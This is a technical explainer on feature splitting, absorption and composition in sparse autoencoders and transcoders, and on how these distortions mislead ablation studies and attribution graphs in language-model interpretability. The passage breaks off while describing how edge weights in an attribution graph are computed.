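# How feature absorption and splitting affect circuit tracing and feature steering

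## Dictionary latents, splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. These lists are the model's activations, and the running version that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. The numbers mean little to a person, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each entry in the set is called a latent.

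Researchers use latents as nodes in diagrams of how a model computed an answer, and adjust them to change what the model does. For both purposes, they would like one latent to represent one property of the model, but often no single latent does. Feature splitting divides a property among several latents. In feature absorption, the latent for a property fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents the property there instead.

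### From neurons to latents

A neuron is one coordinate in the hidden layer of an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token position separately. Neurons are poor units for explaining a network because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual explanation, superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a coordinate. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has coordinates should be able to recover those directions.

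*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes features from latents. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this word starts with S", and a latent is a learned unit that may or may not track that property. Many other researchers, including Ameisen and colleagues, also call the learned units features.

The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation $a$, it computes

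$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the activation with one row of $W_{enc}$, adds a bias, and applies a non-linearity $\sigma$, typically a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Latent $i$ fires when $f_i$ is above zero. The second equation is the decoder. The reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is the sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$, one per latent, each multiplied by its latent's $f_i$, plus a bias. The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction, but the architecture does not require the two to match.

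Training minimises a loss which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a low L0 means a sparse SAE. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly instead of using a penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $k$ per token over a batch.

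Sparsity is an imperfect proxy for what researchers want, which is latents that people can interpret. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly but would teach us nothing about the model.

A transcoder differs from an SAE in its target. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so its latents describe a step of computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear map that runs from input to output alongside the latents, and call the result a skip transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), latents at layer $\ell'$ read the residual stream there and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder for each.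 The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'} .$$

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs, explains that an ordinary transcoder keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. Ameisen and colleagues use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the computation behind a single prompt. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the largest CLT they had trained for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a varied set of prompts. CLT training also includes a sparsity penalty, in a slightly different mathematical form.

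### Three distortions

*Splitting* is the simplest. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version in which one dictionary has a latent that fires with strength $z(x)$ on an input $x$. A second dictionary divides the inputs into separate sets and has one latent for each. These latents also fire with strength $z(x)$, but each fires only on inputs in its own set, and all of them write the same vector.

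Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of feature splitting in Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. An SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 0 has two latents that align with "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens with an uppercase "L". Together they cover the feature. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this much of a problem, since a researcher can easily identify both. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about splitting in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a latent for punctuation marks splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, no latent for punctuation remains, although the model may well use that general category. The direction for punctuation remains only as a component of each specific latent's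 decoder vector.

*Absorption* requires a hierarchy of features. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent and another the child if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of the feature for the word "short". Absorption happens when the parent's latent doesn't activate on inputs where the child is present, and the child's latent adds the parent's direction instead.

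In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 detects "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), but it does not fire on the token "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the feature. Ablating it by setting its activation to zero showed that the model relied on it to spell the word.

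The gaps are hard to see from the inputs that activate a latent most strongly. For latent 6510, these inputs are words with S, so the label seems right. Karvonen and colleagues describe the typical result as a latent that fires on 95% of the tokens it should and misses an arbitrary 5%.

*Composition* combines features that have no such relation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, whose decoder vector is the sum of the blue and square directions. Something similar seems to happen in trained SAEs. When they trained another SAE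 on the decoder vectors of an existing one, it decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

An absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", is also a composite latent, because its decoder vector contains both the word and its first letter. In absorption, the parent feature "starts with S" keeps its own latent, which still fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A composite latent for a colour and a shape, such as "blue square", combines features that don't imply each other, and the dictionary may lose its separate latents for blue and for square entirely.

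### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues ruled out poor training and the untidiness of real language models as explanations for absorption, using a toy experiment in which they knew the true features. The four features were unit vectors at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with strength 1. Each input was the sum of the features present. The researchers trained an SAE with exactly four latents on 100 million such inputs.

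When the features came and went independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, one latent to each feature. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Feature 1 still appeared in 5% of inputs, but only in inputs that also contained feature 0. The SAE now learned this:

| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |
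| 2 | feature 3 is present | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 is present | feature 2 |

Latent 0's decoder still writes the correct direction, so inspecting the decoder alone doesn't reveal the problem. The problem is that the encoder has learned not to activate latent 0 when feature 1 is present.

The reason is the number of active latents. On an input that contains features 0 and 1, an SAE with one clean latent per feature needs two latents, while the SAE in the table needs one and reconstructs the input just as exactly. On an input with feature 0 alone, both use one latent. The table's solution would go wrong only on an input with feature 1 but not feature 0, since latent 1 would also write the absent feature 0. The hierarchy guarantees that this input never occurs, so the SAE in the table uses fewer latents without adding any reconstruction error.

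Chanin and colleagues also prove a version of this. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows for the two latents are $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and $f_1$, and the decoder columns are $f_0$ and $f_1 + \delta f_0$. On an input with both features, latent 0 fires with strength $1-\delta$ and latent 1 with strength 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1 ,$$

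which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{both}$ is the probability of seeing both features and $p_{parent}$ that of seeing the parent alone, the expected sparsity penalty from these latents, before the coefficient $\lambda$, is

$$p_{both}(2 - \delta) + p_{parent} .$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, from 0.30 to 0.25 with the toy experiment's frequencies (0.05 and 0.20). Training that lowers the loss will therefore push towards absorption.

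The proof compares solutions only within this one family of weights. It also lets the absorbing latent's decoder vector grow to length $\sqrt{2}$, while standard SAEs, as Karvonen and colleagues describe them, keep decoder vectors at a fixed length. Fixing the length at 1 would remove only part of the saving. Latent 1 would then have to fire at about 1.41 on an input with both features, where the activations of two clean latents would add up to 2, and the expected penalty would be about 0.27.

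Real features are less regular than these, and Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time. When they let the strength of feature 0, the parent, vary, its latent no longer always switched off completely, an effect they call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 without the child. At a parent strength of 0.75, it did not fire. The absorbing latent can write the two features only in a fixed proportion, so the parent's latent fires weakly to correct the proportion. Even with this correction, the two latents' activations summed to 1.49 when both features had strength 1, well short of the features' combined strength of 2.

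Absorption also occurred without strict implication. With feature 0 present in 95% of the cases of feature 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. This matters because hierarchies of ordinary concepts usually have exceptions.

Absorption also occurred with a different sparsity mechanism. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations, showed it when trained on twelve features with an average of two active latents allowed per input. When the number of active latents is limited, absorption improves reconstruction because each latent left inactive makes room for another. Bussmann and colleagues got the same result from a standard SAE on a larger tree of features, where the parent feature's latent did not activate when one of its child features was present.

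### Measuring splitting and absorption

To measure either distortion in a language model, researchers need a feature whose presence they can check. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters but omitted the letter for the final word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, and took its direction as the model's direction for that letter.

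Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing to detect splitting. They trained a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that shrinks most weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary classifier on those alone. They repeated this for $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted an additional latent as part of a split feature if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L" at layer 0, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and no later step added as much as 0.01. For "N", no step added as much as 0.01. They report that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 works about as well.

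The absorption rate builds on this. Because the pieces of a split feature count as its main latents, a missing sibling does not pass for absorption. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues then

1. collected the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires;
2. estimated, for every latent active on such a token, how much its ablation would hurt the model's preference for the correct letter over the others;
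3. counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect led the runner-up by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues say this conservative measure probably underestimates the problem. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption. It also misses cases where several latents together take over the parent's direction. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because attention has by then copied the spelling information to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

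They applied both measures to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Both splitting and absorption were more frequent in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more frequent in wider ones. Absorption differed greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

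A higher L0 therefore seems to be only a partial remedy, because it tended to raise recall but lower precision. Latents in sparse SAEs seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many cases of the right one, while latents in dense SAEs tended to do the opposite. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched the linear probe at any setting.

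There is also evidence beyond spelling that dictionary width affects splitting. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 Small dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction and so carried new information, while others worsened it because they repeated information the SAE already had. According to Bussmann and colleagues' account of these results, only about a third of the latents in a dictionary twice the size represent something new, and the rest more sparsely represent information the smaller dictionary already captured.

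### Measurements since 2025

Karvonen and colleagues revised the absorption measure so that it works at every layer and registers partial cases. They dropped the ablation. For each token they compute how much of the probe's direction the main latents write, $M$, and how much the other latents write, $A$. If the main latents fall short of what the activation contains, the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

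and otherwise it is zero. The average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly is the SAE's absorption score.

The revision makes the score less certain because, in the published settings, any active latent that writes a positive amount of the probe's direction counts towards $A$, however small its alignment. Some of the score may therefore come from accidental overlap, and the score doesn't show that the model uses what those latents write. It also isn't comparable with Chanin and colleagues' rates.

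The trends nevertheless agree. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption increased in every design as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. The finding about width is limited because all the SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so the wide ones had less data per latent. The patterns also looked substantially different on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which the researchers attributed to that model handling spelling and similar concepts less well.

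Work from 2026 mostly keeps this framework. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter task and the 0.03 threshold. It measures composition separately, as the average cosine similarity between each latent's decoder vector and its nearest neighbour's, since latents that share a component should point in similar directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. It reports the average share of the feature that other latents contribute, along with a stricter count of full absorption, which requires the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the feature. This extension is useful because almost everything known about how often absorption occurs comes from spelling, where each parent feature has thousands of children and a token-specific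 latent can absorb any of them.

Researchers who draw circuits often use transcoders instead of SAEs, so it matters whether transcoders have the same fault. Paulo and colleagues ran the *SAEBench* absorption test on both, using SAEs that they had trained on MLP outputs. These are their scores for Gemma-2-2B, as percentages, where lower is better:

| Layer | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
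| 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |
| 22 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 |

The skip transcoder does better at three layers out of four, but the spreads are wide, and the results for the other two models favor the SAE overall. On Llama 3.2 1B, the scores at layer 0 were 80.7 for the SAE and 4.7 for the skip transcoder, while at layer 14 they were 0.1 and 52.0. The skip transcoder had the lower score at seven of the 18 layers tested across the three models. Paulo and colleagues list absorption in their introduction among the things that transcoders improve. The scores fit their discussion better, where they write that transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs", because changing the prediction target does not reduce the pressure to use few latents.

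The same reasoning should apply to CLTs, because their loss also penalises active latents. But Paulo and colleagues tested only transcoders that write to a single layer, and those transcoders' scores vary too much from layer to layer for even a rough estimate of how common absorption is in a CLT.

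## What ablating a latent measures when a feature has been absorbed

To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers ablate it and measure how much the output changes. On a token where a more specific latent has absorbed a feature, the feature's own latent is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing, even if the model depends on the feature there. The effect appears only when researchers ablate the absorbing latent. On the next token, the feature's own latent may fire normally, and ablating it may then change the output. An ablation measures what one latent contributed on one token, which can be a poor guide to how much the model relies on a feature that has been absorbed.

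### Ablating the latents on "short"

Chanin and colleagues splice the SAE into the model by replacing the activation $a$ with $\hat{a} + e$, where $\hat{a}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e = a - \hat{a}$ is its error. This sum equals $a$, so the splice alone doesn't change the output. They then calculate a metric from the output, set one latent to zero at one token, recalculate the metric and restore the latent before testing the next. The error term stays fixed at its original value, so ablating latent $i$ subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation, where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder vector.

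Their metric is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{|L|-1}\sum_{l \in L,\, l \neq y} g[l] ,$$

where $L$ is the set of capital letters, $y$ is the correct one and $g$ gives the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. For "short", $m$ is the logit of S minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

On the word "short", latent 1085 fires instead of latent 6510, the layer-3 SAE's latent for "starts with S". Ablating latent 1085 on this word lowered the metric by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400.

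This is a large effect for a latent so weakly aligned with the probe for "starts with S". But alignment is only half of what determines the contribution. If $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, latent $i$ adds

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

along it, so latent 1085's strong activation makes up for its weak alignment.

The ablation alone doesn't rule out another explanation. Latent 1085's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, so only about 1.4% of its squared length lies along the probe. The ablation also removes the other 98.6%, which presumably includes whatever else the model represents about the word "short". Later layers might use that information to produce the spelling, or subtracting such a large vector might simply disrupt the model.

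Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after projecting the probe direction out of the latent, which amounts to replacing its decoder vector $d$ with

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p .$$

Ablating the latent now subtracts $f d'$ and leaves its contribution along $p$ in the activation. The subtracted vector is more than 99% as long as before, but ablating the latent no longer has a significant effect. This rules out both alternatives and shows that the model was relying on the small component along the probe, which came from the "short" latent rather than the "starts with S" latent.

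The control covers one token in one SAE, and the metric measures only the effect on the first letter. The rest of latent 1085's vector may well matter for other things the model does with the word. Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate counts cases with the same pattern of one dominant latent. They say that any required lead from 0.5 to 3.0 should work as well as the 1.0 they chose, because the effects are typically so far apart.

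### A worked example

The "short" experiment reduces to two directions. Let $p$ stand for the parent feature and $c$ for the child, with both vectors of length 1 and at right angles. On an input with both features, the activation is $p + c$. A clean dictionary represents it with two latents, each firing at 1. In an absorbing dictionary, the parent's latent is silent, and a single latent with decoder vector $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ fires at $\sqrt{2}$. Its contribution is

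$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c ,$$

so both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly.

Suppose that a later part of the model reads the parent feature by taking the dot product of the activation with $p$, and another part reads the child feature in the same way with $c$. Before any ablation, both readouts are 1. Ablating each latent in turn gives:

| Dictionary | Ablated latent | Remaining activation | Readout of $p$ | Readout of $c$ |
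|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | parent | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | child | $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing | parent | $p + c$ | 1 | 1 |
| Absorbing | absorbing latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbing dictionary, ablating the parent's latent has no effect on the readout of $p$. Ablating the absorbing latent removes the whole readout but also removes $c$, so no ablation of a whole latent removes the parent feature and leaves the child. Projecting $p$ out of the absorbing latent first, as in the "short" experiment, would reduce its decoder vector to $c/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating it would then leave the readout of $p$ at 1.

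When absorption is partial, the effect of ablation is split between the parent's latent and the absorbing latent. With the weights from Chanin and colleagues' proof, ablating the parent's latent lowers the readout of $p$ by $1-\delta$ and ablating the absorbing latent lowers it by $\delta$, so the two effects add up to 1 for every $\delta$. In the toy training run where the parent's latent still fired at 0.22, that latent would account for 0.22 of the effect and the absorbing latent for about 0.78. The model uses the feature in the same way however the effect is split.

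Averaging over many inputs doesn't solve this. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, full absorption leaves the parent's latent with 80% of the total effect on the readout of $p$. The latent may therefore seem to represent the parent well, even though it has no effect on a fifth of the inputs where the parent is present. When a parent has many children, each absorbing latent fires on few inputs and contributes little to the total, so a ranking by average effect may leave out all of them.

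Comparing a normal prompt with an altered one has the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from SAE latents by comparing a clean input with a corrupted one, so only latents whose activation differs between the two receive a non-zero attribution score. If the corrupted prompt replaces "short" with a word that starts with another letter, a "starts with S" latent should be inactive on both. It would then score zero and be left out of the circuit.

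When a feature splits, sibling latents write the same direction but fire on different inputs, like the lowercase and uppercase latents for "starts with L". On a token with a lowercase "l", ablating the lowercase latent removes the feature and ablating the uppercase one does nothing. Ablating a sibling has no effect wherever another sibling is active instead, just as ablating an absorbed parent's latent has no effect where an absorbing latent is active. But in the idealised case, ablating all the siblings removes the feature everywhere and removes nothing else. Ablating a parent's latent together with its absorbing latents also removes the feature everywhere, but it removes every child feature too.

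### When do two latents have the same effect?

If researchers could identify latents with the same effect on the output, they could put siblings back together. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity for this purpose, and their analysis shows why it fails for siblings. Let $G$ be the part of the model after the SAE. Ablating latent $j$ on input $x$ changes the output by

$$\Delta_j(x) = G\big(a(x) - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G\big(a(x)\big) .$$

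The causal similarity of two latents is a cosine between these changes, calculated over the whole distribution of inputs:

$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle \Delta_j, \Delta_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_k\|^2}} .$$

They then approximate $G$ by its slope. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the change in each output per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. For a small ablation, $\Delta_j \approx -f_j\,J d_j$. If $J$ is the same for every input, it comes out of the averages, and the similarity separates into two factors:

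$$s(j,k) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}} \cdot \frac{\langle J d_j, J d_k\rangle}{\|J d_j\|\,\|J d_k\|} .$$

The first factor is co-activation, which is high when the two latents fire on the same inputs in similar proportions. The second is the cosine between their decoder vectors after later layers have transformed them.

Siblings that write the same vector have a transformed cosine of 1. But if they never fire together, $f_j f_k$ is zero on every input, so their co-activation and causal similarity are both zero. A causal similarity of zero can therefore mean that the latents do unrelated things or that they do the same thing on different inputs. The transformed cosine alone distinguishes these cases, so it would make sense to report it separately from co-activation.

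The plain decoder cosine isn't a safe substitute. Suvorikova and colleagues construct latents whose decoder vectors are at right angles but have the same effect, because later layers map both vectors to the same output. They also construct latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors and opposite effects, where later layers respond only to the small difference between the vectors and not to the large component they share.

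The factorisation assumes that $G$ is differentiable, that ablations are small enough for the slope of $G$ to predict their effects well, and that the Jacobian is constant. Transformers violate the last assumption because attention and normalisation respond differently on different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues show that with a varying Jacobian, co-activation weighted by the size of the effects still sets an upper limit on the first-order similarity. Their bound on the approximation error grows with the curvature of $G$ along the path from the original activation to the ablated one, and with the average fourth power of the latents' activations. The fourth-power term could be a problem for absorbing latents, which may fire very strongly, as latent 1085 does.

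The result for siblings holds without these assumptions. Ablating a latent has no effect on inputs where it does not fire. If two latents never fire together, at least one of $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ is therefore zero on every input, so their exact causal similarity is zero.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove the factorisation but don't test it, because their experiments with trained SAEs compare activations. The closest test is in vision models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds. Li paired latents across SAEs so that their decoder vectors matched as closely as possible overall, then ablated each latent and its partner separately. A pair passed if the squared difference between the resulting changes in the encoder's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's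 change.

In the three settings he tested, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. As a check, he also swapped the encoders among the latents in copies of the SAEs, leaving every decoder vector in place. This produced 640 pairs with a decoder cosine of exactly 1. None of them passed, so writing the same direction is not enough to pass if the latents fire on different inputs.

Li also derived the mismatch between two latents at the layer where he edited them. With $\theta$ the angle between their decoder vectors, $\rho$ their co-activation and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation sizes, it is

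$$1 + r^2 - 2r\rho\cos\theta .$$

For latents of equal size, $\rho\cos\theta$ must be at least 0.875 to stay within the limit of 0.25. This product has the same form as Suvorikova and colleagues' factorisation, but leaves out the transformation by later layers. A rule based on the product incorrectly predicted the outcome at the encoder's output for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the directions of the decoders and encoders. He added the product rule after seeing the first results, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of latents.

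Later layers did occasionally matter. One pair had a mismatch of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and the two values were still on opposite sides of the limit when he tested the pair on a third set of images.

Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with several latents from the other SAE, in case one latent had split. In the setting with the most passes, choosing up to eight latents raised the number of passes from 1,790 to only 1,795, and a weighted combination of all the latents raised it to 1,852. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures. Absorption could explain some of the others, since an absorbing latent adds the child's direction to any combination that includes it, but Li didn't test for absorption. His SAEs had 76 to 552 latents active per token, often many more than the language-model SAEs in most absorption studies.

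### How much of a parent has moved

Since no single partner captures a split or absorbed latent, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to match whole dictionaries. They give each latent a mass equal to its average squared activation, scaled so that the masses in each dictionary add up to 1. A transport plan moves all the mass from the latents in one dictionary to those in the other, so that each receiving latent gets exactly its own mass. The best plan minimizes the total mass moved, with mass moved between latents $j$ and $k$ weighted by $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is their co-activation.

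When a latent of mass $m$ splits, the plan sends sibling $i$, with mass $m_i$, a share of $m_i/m$, and the sibling's co-activation with the original latent is $\sqrt{m_i/m}$. With four equal siblings, each has a co-activation of 0.5, and with a hundred, each has 0.1. A search for the closest partner might therefore find no good match, even though the siblings together reproduce the original latent exactly.

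For absorption, they compare a clean dictionary containing a parent and a child latent with one containing the remaining parent latent and an absorbing latent. Let $\varphi$ be the absorbed share of the parent's mass. The best plan divides the mass as follows:

| Clean latent | Sent to remaining parent | Sent to absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $1-\varphi$ | $\varphi$ |
| Child | 0 | 1 |

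With the frequencies from the toy experiment, $\varphi$ is 0.2. The original parent has a co-activation of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with the remaining parent latent and $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with the absorbing one. Someone comparing individual latents would see a good match at 0.89 and could easily overlook the fifth of the parent's activations that the remaining latent misses, which the transport plan shows explicitly.

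These results depend on considering only the latents involved, whereas in a full dictionary thousands of latents could receive the same mass. The absorption model also assumes that the parent and child features have strengths in a fixed proportion wherever both occur, and the calculation with real SAEs includes a smoothing term that spreads mass more widely. In two SAEs trained on a very small language model, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents that responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". Nearly 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second latent's mass. One would expect such lopsided matches if latents divide features differently, though the researchers caution that a transport fraction doesn't show that two latents affect the output equally.

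They give a counterexample in which matching by causal effect reverses part of the plan. It also shows another hazard of ablating absorbing latents, which is that a researcher who mistakes an absorbing latent for the child can get the sign of the child's effect wrong. Suppose each unit of the parent raises an output by 1, each unit of the child lowers it by 1, and the parent is twice as strong as the child wherever both occur. In a clean dictionary, ablating a child latent that fires at 1 raises the output by 1. An absorbing latent combines the child's effect of −1 with the parent's effect of +2, so ablating it lowers the output by 1.

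### Other reasons for a null result

An ablation can also have little effect because the SAE didn't capture the feature. The activation's component along a feature direction $p$ is

$$a \cdot p = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + b_{dec}\cdot p + e \cdot p .$$

Since the usual procedure leaves $e$ unchanged, any part of the feature in the reconstruction error remains even after every latent is ablated. That part could be substantial, as the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B left between 11% and 26% of the variance in the activations unexplained, although these figures don't measure how much of any particular feature was missing. Calculating the terms separately distinguishes absorption, where the missing part of the feature appears in another latent's term, from a failure to reconstruct the feature, where it appears in $e \cdot p$.

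The effect of ablating a latent also depends on the token position. Once attention has copied the first-letter information to the answer position, ablating a latent at the original word has little effect, even if that latent represents the letter perfectly.

The model may also compensate for what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B during factual recall, another increased its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this self-repair in several model families when they ablated individual attention heads. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to the final normalisation, which rescales the activations, and part to small sets of neurons.

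Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation exists before the ablation. They studied how four language models classify statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Some later components already opposed that verdict in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, these "counterweights" opposed the verdict less, and beyond some point they supported it.

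The change was close to a straight line. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement, a later component's contribution is roughly

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On this account, setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily correspond to $\lambda = 0$. It changes the signal by an amount that depends on the neuron's values for the two statements, and can exaggerate or understate the compensation.

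Ahmad and colleagues examined neurons, attention heads and directions in the weights, so it is uncertain how well their line describes SAE latents. If it does describe them, ablating a latent that fires on one statement but not on its partner would take $\lambda$ to −1. An absorbed parent's latent may fire on neither, leaving no signal for the ablation to change.

That difference distinguishes self-repair from absorption. In self-repair, the ablated latent is active and writes the feature, but the output changes less than its contribution would suggest, whereas in full absorption the parent's latent writes nothing. The two can also occur together. If later layers compensate for the loss of an absorbing latent, its measured effect shrinks, and Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate will miss the case if that effect exceeds the next latent's by less than 1.0.

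## How one cause becomes many nodes in an attribution graph

An ablation tests one latent at a time. To follow a computation from the prompt to the answer, researchers draw an attribution graph of many latents and their effects on one another. Splitting and absorption change how many nodes represent one cause, which of those nodes remain after researchers trim the graph, and what labels they have.

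### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with one prompt and a trained CLT. They replace each MLP's output with the CLT's prediction plus the error in that prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position reads from the earlier ones) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The result, which they call a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

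Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes the effects between latents linear. An attention head with a fixed pattern only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, and normalisation with a fixed denominator also multiplies by a constant. The only non-linear step left is each latent's activation threshold.

The graph has a node for each token embedding, each active latent, each error and each likely next token. A latent that fires at three positions gives three nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

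$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. For two latents in a CLT,

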